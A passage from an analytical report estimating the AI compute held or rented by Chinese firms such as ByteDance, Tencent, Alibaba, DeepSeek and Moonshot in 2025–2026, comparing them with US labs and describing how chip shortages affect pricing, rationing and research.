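Suppose Firm A bought early and owns mostly H800s, while Firm B bought later and owns mostly H20s:

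| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| H800s | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| H20s | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | 40,000 + 3,000 = 43,000 | 5,000 + 30,000 = 35,000 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 40,000 + 24,000 = 64,000 | 5,000 + 240,000 = 245,000 |

Firm A has more compute for training, and its real lead would be bigger than the table shows because Firm B would have to connect more than three times as many chips. Firm B has almost four times Firm A's capacity for generating text, so a ranking by arithmetic speed undervalues firms that stockpiled H20s to serve users.

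The unit errs in the opposite direction for Huawei's chips. By peak 8-bit speed, an Nvidia GB300 is worth about 4.5 Ascend 950s. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that it does the work of about three 950DTs in inference, but eight to ten in training once communication delays and failures are included. If that is right, the conversion makes a stock of Ascends look about twice as good for training as it is.

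### ByteDance and Tencent: counting shipments

The best-known figures come from the research firm Omdia. It estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, compared with 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta (Fortune, 2024). Omdia based these estimates on each company's capital expenditure, server shipments and information from vendors and distributors (Xataka On, *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*).

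These numbers seem to put ByteDance slightly ahead of Meta. But the Chinese totals include the H20, as TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* points out, and by 2024 the H20 was almost the only Hopper chip that Nvidia could legally sell to them. If all of the Chinese firms' chips were H20s and all of the American firms' chips matched the H100, the comparison changes completely:

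| Buyer in 2024 | Hopper chips | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent, each | 230,000 | 35,000 | 275,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 | 224,000 |

TechRadar also describes the figures as orders, and some of those chips may have arrived later or not at all.

Omdia's count covers a single year. To estimate the whole stock, one can assume that each firm's share of Nvidia's Chinese sales stayed the same. Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, so 230,000 is 23%. ChinaTalk puts all legal purchases of foreign accelerators, including A100s from before the controls and some AMD chips, at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, and 23% of that is about 106,000. Chinese accelerators add to both totals, probably more for ByteDance, a large Cambricon customer. Any smuggled chips would add more,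 since ChinaTalk counts only legal purchases.

Reports of individual orders are a weaker guide because firms may not receive all the chips they order. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* mentions an order by Tencent for 100,000 to 200,000 H20s in early 2025. Nvidia seems to have delivered less than a third of what Chinese firms ordered during that rush, so Tencent may have received no more than 30,000 to 60,000. Those chips would be equivalent to fewer than 10,000 H100s in processing speed but up to about 70,000 in memory bandwidth.

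The 2026 H200 deliveries matter more. If ByteDance and Tencent split the estimated 90,000 to 120,000 chips evenly, each gained around 50,000 H100-equivalents, although some of those chips may not be running yet.

### Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei: counting output

Outsiders can estimate the compute of firms that design accelerators from their chip production, but must guess how many chips each firm kept. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head has sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s. If Alibaba uses between half and all of them, and its Nvidia capacity is between one-third and 100% of the estimate for Tencent, it has about 70,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents in total.

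Baidu's figure depends heavily on how its Kunlun chips are converted to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts 200,000 Kunlun chips as 25,800 H100-equivalents, or 0.13 each, while the reported speed of the current P800 implies about 0.35. Baidu's chip unit sells roughly half its output to others, so the remaining 100,000 chips could be equivalent to 13,000 to 35,000 H100s. Adding an assumed 7,000 to 25,000 for Baidu's Nvidia chips gives the range in the table. At 0.35 each, the cluster of 30,000 P800s that Baidu announced in 2025 would account for 10,500 H100-equivalents of its total.

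Huawei's compute is the hardest to estimate among the large firms. By ChinaTalk's count, China has acquired about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, together equal to 700,000 H100s. Most went to customers. Each 1% that Huawei kept for its own cloud and its Pangu models would equal 7,000 H100s, and the range in the table assumes it kept between 5% and 25%. The only solid evidence is that Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascends, which sets a minimum far below that range.

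### DeepSeek: the 50,000-chip estimate and the leak

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips. It estimated that about 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and most of the rest were H20s, though many people took the total to mean 50,000 H100s. Together the chips would have the arithmetic speed of about 24,500 H100s.

Nvidia has disputed the claim that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s. DeepSeek's papers document 10,000 A100s at its parent, High-Flyer, and 2,048 H800s, which together have about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s. Papers give only a lower limit on a firm's compute, because a developer has no reason to list machines it didn't use for the model being described.

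A later leak suggests a stock closer to the lower figure. In a meeting transcript that circulated in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards and that most had arrived in the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure could still be right if it included rented chips that DeepSeek no longer uses.

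Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round after the leak. This suggests that the transcript is genuine, but the number in it may not be exact. "H-equivalent" could refer to H100s or to weaker chips of the same generation. A founder raising money to buy chips also has reason to stress how few he has, and he would be unlikely to tell a room of investors about smuggled ones.

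Cunningham also reports, from the transcript, an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. By peak speed, these equal roughly 8,000 H100s if they are 950s and 12,000 if they are 910Cs. The table's range is wide mainly because it is unclear whether Liang's 20,000 includes these chips.

DeepSeek's compute stock is probably growing fast. The company raised nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Liang expected Huawei's training chips to start arriving as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would add four times the compute stock Liang described.

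### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax: working back from models

Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used to train Kimi K3, its largest model. A commentator in 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* guesses that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with several thousand Hopper-class chips but no large installation of Nvidia's newest racks.

The model's size allows a rough check. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot has not published the amount of training text, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the figure for a comparable Chinese model. The calculation is then:

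1. Pretraining takes 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. At the average speed of DeepSeek's H800s, 343 trillion operations a second, that is about 740,000 chip-days.
3. Finishing in 90 days would take about 8,200 H800s.

Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Five times the final run's 740,000 chip-days is about what 10,000 H800s provide in a year. Moonshot also needs chips to serve its users, so 10,000 is a reasonable minimum, while the upper end of 40,000 is a guess.

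The only published number for Zhipu comes from China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool*, which states, without citing a source, that the company trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. That would be a sixth of all the 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count and equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, so the figure is a plausible upper limit but a poor central estimate.

No comparable figure is available for MiniMax. Its estimated range starts at 2,000 because DeepSeek needed about that many H800s for V3. Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and found that Moonshot was hiring people to procure cloud capacity, while MiniMax was planning its own data centres. Such advertisements show how a firm gets its compute and what it intends to build, but not how much it has.

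### Why power and spending are poor guides in China

Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's compute fairly well because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among the kinds of chip Nvidia was selling and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

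The same approach gives too high a figure for ByteDance. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, it would have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than most estimates of China's total compute. Much of the space must therefore hold ordinary servers or weaker accelerators, or still be empty.

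Capital expenditure can be an equally misleading measure of a firm's compute. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That would buy about 325,000 Ascend 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, roughly as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in the whole year. Much of the money must have gone to buildings, other equipment and prepayments for later deliveries.

National totals provide a limit on what the firms can have between them. ChinaTalk's count of chips comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

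| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

A second ChinaTalk article started from demand and also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that China's AI services keep 237,000 running continuously and need 431,000 once idle time is included, while training takes another 128,000. It then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which multiplies the total by five. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

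The match between the two articles is therefore weak confirmation. The assumption that four-fifths of the country's chips are idle or not yet installed is also hard to reconcile with the shortage Chinese firms describe.

### Chips owned, rented and free for research

ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space in China but can still own the servers inside. Abroad, it mostly rents the chips as well. Counting the chips it rents abroad could change its compute total more than any correction to the figures for China.

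ByteDance has documented leases for about 87,000 H100-equivalents and Tencent for about 48,000, though some of the chips may not be running yet. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent a million H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range for rentals from American cloud providers alone, from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper limit is roughly what those providers would have left after serving American AI laboratories, so the actual figure is unlikely to be that high.

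Not all the compute a firm can access is available for developing models. When demand rises, firms serve users first because those users are paying. On 19 July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers and said it would devote all its existing compute to current ones, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*. Taken literally, this would leave no existing compute for research.

DeepSeek's position may be easier. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends running mainly its smaller V4 model could process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day, while demand was between 3 trillion and 10 trillion. Serving users would then take up between a fifth and nine-tenths of the Ascends, leaving the Nvidia chips for training and experiments.

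Even so, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that this would require 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, not counting research. By peak speed, either stock equals 100,000 H100s or slightly more, at least five times what he said DeepSeek had. He may have been too optimistic about the Huawei chips, because at Cunningham's training ratio of eight or ten to one, 200,000 Ascends would do the work of only 20,000 to 25,000 GB300s.

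### Comparison with American laboratories

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares them with ByteDance and DeepSeek on the same date. The low end of DeepSeek's range is based on the chips mentioned in its papers, and the high end is the SemiAnalysis estimate.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
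|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| ByteDance, owned chips | – | 80,000–200,000 |
| DeepSeek | – | 5,000–25,000 |

OpenAI had between nine and 22 times as much compute as ByteDance owned. This comparison favors OpenAI because the American figures include rented chips, which supply almost all of OpenAI's compute, while ByteDance's figure covers only chips it owns. If ByteDance used half of the one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad, its total would be around 650,000, about the same as SpaceXAI's and more than a third of OpenAI's. The November 2026 rule on remote access puts this rented compute at risk.

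The table also overstates ByteDance's compute relative to Google's and Meta's. Epoch AI tried to exclude the chips that Google and Meta use to recommend content and advertisements, but the ByteDance figure includes chips that recommend videos to Douyin's users. A comparison of whole companies would count all of Google's chips, which total about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch.

The gap in research compute is probably the widest. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. DeepSeek's whole stock in mid-2026 was about a fortieth of that. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was catching up while using a twentieth of American compute, but he may have been comparing individual models rather than whole companies.

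Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk's figures put the chips inside China at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is consistent with that estimate if rented capacity is excluded. With rented chips included, China has nearly half as much compute as the five American developers combined.

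Chinese compute is also spread over many more firms. Liang complained to investors that the United States concentrates its resources in about three developers while China divides them among too many, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). He expected three or four to survive. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its own model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham thinks these were probably Ascend 910Bs or similar chips. If so, the cluster's peak speed matched that of about 17,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the compute Liang said DeepSeek had.

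## What shortage does to firms with less compute

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have rented most of the accelerators they use. The big Chinese clouds that rent out chips (Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud) also sell competing models. When chips are scarce, each cloud company has to choose between giving them to its own developers and renting them to customers.

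### Renting from competitors

The big cloud providers have good commercial reasons to keep supplying AI start-ups. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes the model developers as major customers for the providers' AI compute. But a start-up's supply also depends on how much compute its provider needs for itself, and that can change within a year.

Tencent put its own needs first in 2025 and accepted slower cloud growth. By the third quarter of 2026 it was giving more compute to GPU rental and paid model access, and its cloud revenue was 35% higher than a year earlier, according to its results for that quarter. Its capital expenditure had risen more than sixfold over the same period, so cloud customers probably got only a small part of what it bought. Alibaba has said more explicitly that the best chips from its T-Head unit will go first to its own model development.

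The documents that Zhipu and MiniMax published for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026 show roughly what renting compute costs. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu had revenue of $27.3 million and a net loss of $329 million in the first half of 2025. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* reports that research and development cost nearly 1.6 billion yuan in those six months, with more than 70% of it going to computing services. Zhipu therefore spent at least 1.1 billion yuan (about $156 million) on compute for research, almost six times its revenue. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 18,000 H800s around the clock for the six months, in the middle of the range estimated for Zhipu in 2026.

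Zhipu sought to raise around HK$5 billion from the listing. That would have covered about two years of research compute at its early 2025 rate of spending, if Zhipu had spent the money on nothing else.

MiniMax owned no training clusters. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that the company calls this a "light-asset" strategy and has rented from many cloud providers. Its prospectus identifies them only by letter. Of those ChinaTalk lists, five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore, and one is incorporated in both countries. With that many suppliers, MiniMax could move work if one of them raised prices or ran short. Having many suppliers helps less when all of them are short at once, and any capacity MiniMax rents outside China may now fall under the US remote access rule.

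Both companies have since started to move away from renting. According to Zhang Beibei's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026), Zhipu is putting 30 billion yuan into compute and runs an inference cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, which handles all the online traffic of its GLM-5.3-Flash model. MiniMax is also building capacity with Chinese chips, but Zhang considers that capacity unproven.

### Investment paid in cloud credit

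A cloud company can also pay for a stake in a start-up with computing time. Alibaba disclosed that it had invested about $800 million in Moonshot in its financial year to March 2024, for a stake of about 36%. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba paid part of this in credits for its cloud.

Credits suit both sides when chips are scarce. The start-up gets access to a cluster it could not have bought, and the investor gets shares and a customer that will spend the money on the investor's servers. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million of credit pays for about 5,700 chips for a year.

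Credits are worth less to the start-up than cash. It can't spend them at another cloud or on salaries, and it has no chips to keep when the credits run out. Its engineers also adapt their software to the investor's systems, which makes it harder to switch clouds. A credit guarantees a price but not necessarily a delivery date, so it is worth less if the cloud has no free machines.

Moonshot now has more choice. It raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), many times what Alibaba had invested in it two years earlier. But it still runs Kimi K3 partly on Alibaba's chips, even though Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen compete for the same customers.

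### Rationing and price rises

Zhipu was among the first to turn customers away. On 21 January 2026 it announced that it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding plan by 80% from 23 January. Zhipu wanted to protect existing users from slow service at peak times, according to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills. On 12 February Zhipu raised the plan's price by at least 30% for new subscribers, Li and Cash reported for Reuters.

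Coding assistants use especially large amounts of compute because they reread a lot of code and may work on a single request for many minutes. A developer who pays a flat monthly fee can use far more compute than the fee covers, so extra sales can worsen both the service and the company's finances. Zhipu's price rise therefore partly corrected a price that had been too low, and would probably have come eventually even with plenty of chips.

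In April, DeepSeek tied both V4-Pro's price and V4's capacity to the supply of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The South China Morning Post reported that the company warned V4 would be limited in how many requests it could handle at a time until those chips arrived in the second half of the year.

DeepSeek introduced new limits on its website and app on 15 November. Users can no longer continue long conversations that they have left inactive for 72 hours, and only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file are read. The on-screen messages cite insufficient compute, according to *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (Yang Zirui, 2026). Some users replied that they would happily pay for a subscription. DeepSeek was not immediately short of money after its October fundraising, but many of the Ascend chips it plans to install will probably not arrive until 2027.

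Moonshot said on 19 July that 48 hours of demand for its Kimi K3 model had brought it close to the limits of its capacity, and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added machines. Shen (2026), who quotes the statement in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

Moonshot could have raised its prices instead, but it was about to publish K3's parameters, after which any company with enough chips could offer the same model. This is a particular problem for open-model developers with too little compute to serve the demand they create, because the big clouds can serve it and keep much of the revenue. Moonshot has tried to recover some of that money with a custom licence, according to 虎嗅网.

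### Fewer experiments and later models

In November 2026 Li Zhaofeng interviewed anonymous researchers at Chinese AI companies for *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (2026). One researcher at a large technology group said he could use more than a thousand accelerators at peak times, and another had a few hundred a day. A researcher at an independent developer said it could take half a day of asking to get one or two servers, usually eight to 16 accelerators, for an experiment.

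The researcher at the independent firm thought the firm could still train a large model by putting all its chips into one run. But it could not run alternatives in parallel, so a failed run would delay the whole programme, which makes unusual ideas risky. A firm with ten times the compute can try several designs and discard most of them.

A shortage of compute also limits reinforcement learning for agents. An agent can take an hour to attempt a task once, or five to ten hours if the task is long, and it occupies the chips throughout. A supplier of training data told Li Zhaofeng that teams short of chips therefore mostly fine-tune their models on examples of such tasks and skip the reinforcement learning.

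In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with fewer total operations. DeepSeek planned to correct this with more pretraining. It also reported that V3.2 often needed to generate more tokens to match the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the compute saved in training is needed at inference.

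By November, Yang Zirui was reporting that Chinese developers were updating their models more slowly and seeking growth in office software and tools for agents. Tencent has far more resources, but it also expects its next Hunyuan model to take longer.

Some firms stopped competing to build the largest models. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI gave up pretraining very large models around the start of 2025, and part of its team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. Lee argued that only the biggest companies could afford to continue. By that spring, 01.AI was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, another start-up, narrowed its work to medicine.

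A lack of chips was probably not the main reason 01.AI stopped large-scale pretraining. The company changed course several months before Lee had expected its Nvidia stockpile to run out. Open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had made the expense of training another hard to justify. Moonshot faced a similar shortage and competition from the same free models, but continued large-scale pretraining.

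### What company leaders say about the limit

In July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese publication Waves that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to less efficient use of data.

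At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and called even that very optimistic. Alibaba was one of the Chinese firms best supplied with compute, but according to Bloomberg, Lin explained that meeting customers' demand used up most of it, while OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to research on its next models.

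Others at the same event disagreed about China's prospects. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap might not have narrowed at all, because American companies had unreleased models. According to Li Zhaofeng, Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought a Chinese lead was fairly likely.

The mood improved in the summer, after Moonshot released K3. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, then estimated that Chinese models were three to five months behind American ones, down from six to nine.

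Since then, the November rule on remote access has made executives more cautious about the short term. Tencent's Martin Lau said that the American restrictions would slow AI down but that Chinese suppliers would catch up (财新网, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026). Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects compute to remain short for another two years (Kong Haili, *国产算力 涉过那条河*, 2026). Both men were addressing investors and had reason to present the shortage as temporary. Alibaba also sells chips, so the long shortage Wu forecasts would benefit part of its business.

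### Does more compute mean a better model?

Two outside rankings from the second half of 2026 offer a partial test of whether having more compute keeps ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ahead of the start-ups. In July, Arena AI, which asks people to compare the work of different models, ranked Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for front-end code (the part of a website that users see). According to Tencent, its Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on 6 November on Agent Arena, which rates how well agents complete tasks.

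| Firm | Estimated compute, H100-equivalents | Recent large model | Size or outside ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 80,000–180,000 | Hy4 | First among Chinese models on Agent Arena, November |
| Alibaba | 70,000–180,000 | Qwen4 Max | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| DeepSeek | 15,000–35,000 | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Moonshot | 10,000–40,000 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters; above leading US models on Arena's front-end ranking, July |

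The November result matches the firms' order by compute, but the July result does not. Moonshot had perhaps a quarter of Tencent's compute or less, yet it made a larger model than Alibaba's, and its model ranked above two of the best American ones on a popular task. However, the two rankings cover different skills, and each had a newly released model at or near the top, so release timing may explain the results as much as the developers' resources do. The compute estimates for Tencent and Alibaba also date from the end of 2025, and Tencent has bought a great deal more compute since.

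Huawei can keep as many of its own Ascend chips as it likes, but its Pangu models have attracted far less attention than Kimi or DeepSeek. Meituan has a large cluster of Chinese accelerators, but Li Zhaofeng reports that the company started from a thousand chips and needed three years of work on software, communication and reliability to train its LongCat-2.0 model.

Compute rank predicts so little among these firms partly because one final training run needs only a fraction of a large group's chips. Moonshot probably has just enough compute to pretrain K3, and ByteDance or Alibaba could do it several times over. But a large group also needs its accelerators for shopping, video, advertising and cloud services, while a start-up can give one model a much larger share of its smaller stock.

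Developers with little compute can also use distillation, which means training their models on a stronger model's answers. This saves much of the work of finding good answers. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation in September 2026, and Anthropic said in October that unauthorised distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data from Claude. The data supplier who spoke to Li Zhaofeng thought the tighter defences could hurt Chinese models more than the chip shortage. But Moonshot emphasised pretraining more for K3 than it had before, according to 虎嗅网, so distillation is unlikely to fully explain its success.

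Compute is a much better guide to how many people a firm can serve. Zhipu's anonymously released model Ox-Alpha processed 62 trillion tokens in total on an overseas platform, according to Zhang Beibei's figures. Tencent's WorkBuddy processes more than that every day.

### Does scarcity protect the large firms?

The argument that efficiency makes up for scarce compute starts by comparing China with America. Azhar and Petrovic, who joined a visit to 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers, argue in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) that China has an eighth of America's usable AI compute but that its models are only six to eight months behind. They would expect a lag of more than two years from the usual relationship between compute and performance. They conclude that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as that relationship predicts. If so, China's compute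 would be equivalent to between half and seven-eighths of America's.

Some of the savings are easy to verify. According to Azhar and Petrovic, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the intermediate results that a chip must store for each conversation by 93%. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on one H20, that reduction would let about 280 conversations of 4,000 tokens fit in memory instead of 19, although the chip's arithmetic speed would become the limit well before that. Azhar and Petrovic also found that several developers adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) argued that Chinese start-ups had learned to work with less, and so to charge less, because of the export controls.

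The figure of four to seven is weaker evidence than it looks. Azhar and Petrovic derive it from the short lag between the models, so anything else that shortens the lag, including distillation, counts as efficiency. American developers may also hold back their strongest models, as Tang Jie pointed out, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods. Azhar and Petrovic say latent attention spread through the whole industry within a year, so Alibaba and ByteDance can use it on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

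The large groups' main advantage may be that they can afford to lose money for longer. Tencent's third-quarter operating profit, excluding certain one-off and non-cash items, was 68.1 billion yuan. According to its results, the figure would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products. Those products cost it about 15 billion yuan in three months, more than six times what Zhipu lost in the first half of 2025. 虎嗅网 reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of only about $2 billion in August 2026. They have no games or advertising business to cover losses.

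The expense is straining even the largest companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Tencent is cutting some loss-making businesses to free up money for next year's chips, a person close to the company told Kong Haili. These groups can cut other activities to protect AI, but Rhodium expects the start-ups to depend on stock market investors continuing to fund them, because it thinks the state will keep favouring chipmakers over model developers in its funding.

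The rule on remote access could widen the gap. An investor told Li Zhaofeng that if the large groups can no longer rent abroad, they will buy up every chip available in China. In November a server with eight Nvidia B300s cost more than 20 million yuan in China, five times the price at the start of the year, and buyers could not find a steady supply even at that price. That is about $370,000 a chip, or $14 an hour when spread over three years, excluding electricity, compared with the $1.80 to $3.00 an hour that Tencent agreed to pay for B200s in Japan. BIS has licensed no B300s for China, so these servers are presumably smuggled. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, but Li Zhaofeng doubted this would soon bring more chips to China.

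Small firms can switch to Chinese accelerators, but the lost time hurts them more than it hurts large firms. The researcher at the independent developer estimated that adapting to the chips would take three to six months, which he thought a model company might not be able to spare. A colleague in the industry said that rivals had tried to hire Meituan's engineers after it trained LongCat-2.0. Once a few teams have solved the problems of adapting, others can copy them or recruit from them, and the large groups can offer recruits higher pay and more chips to work with.
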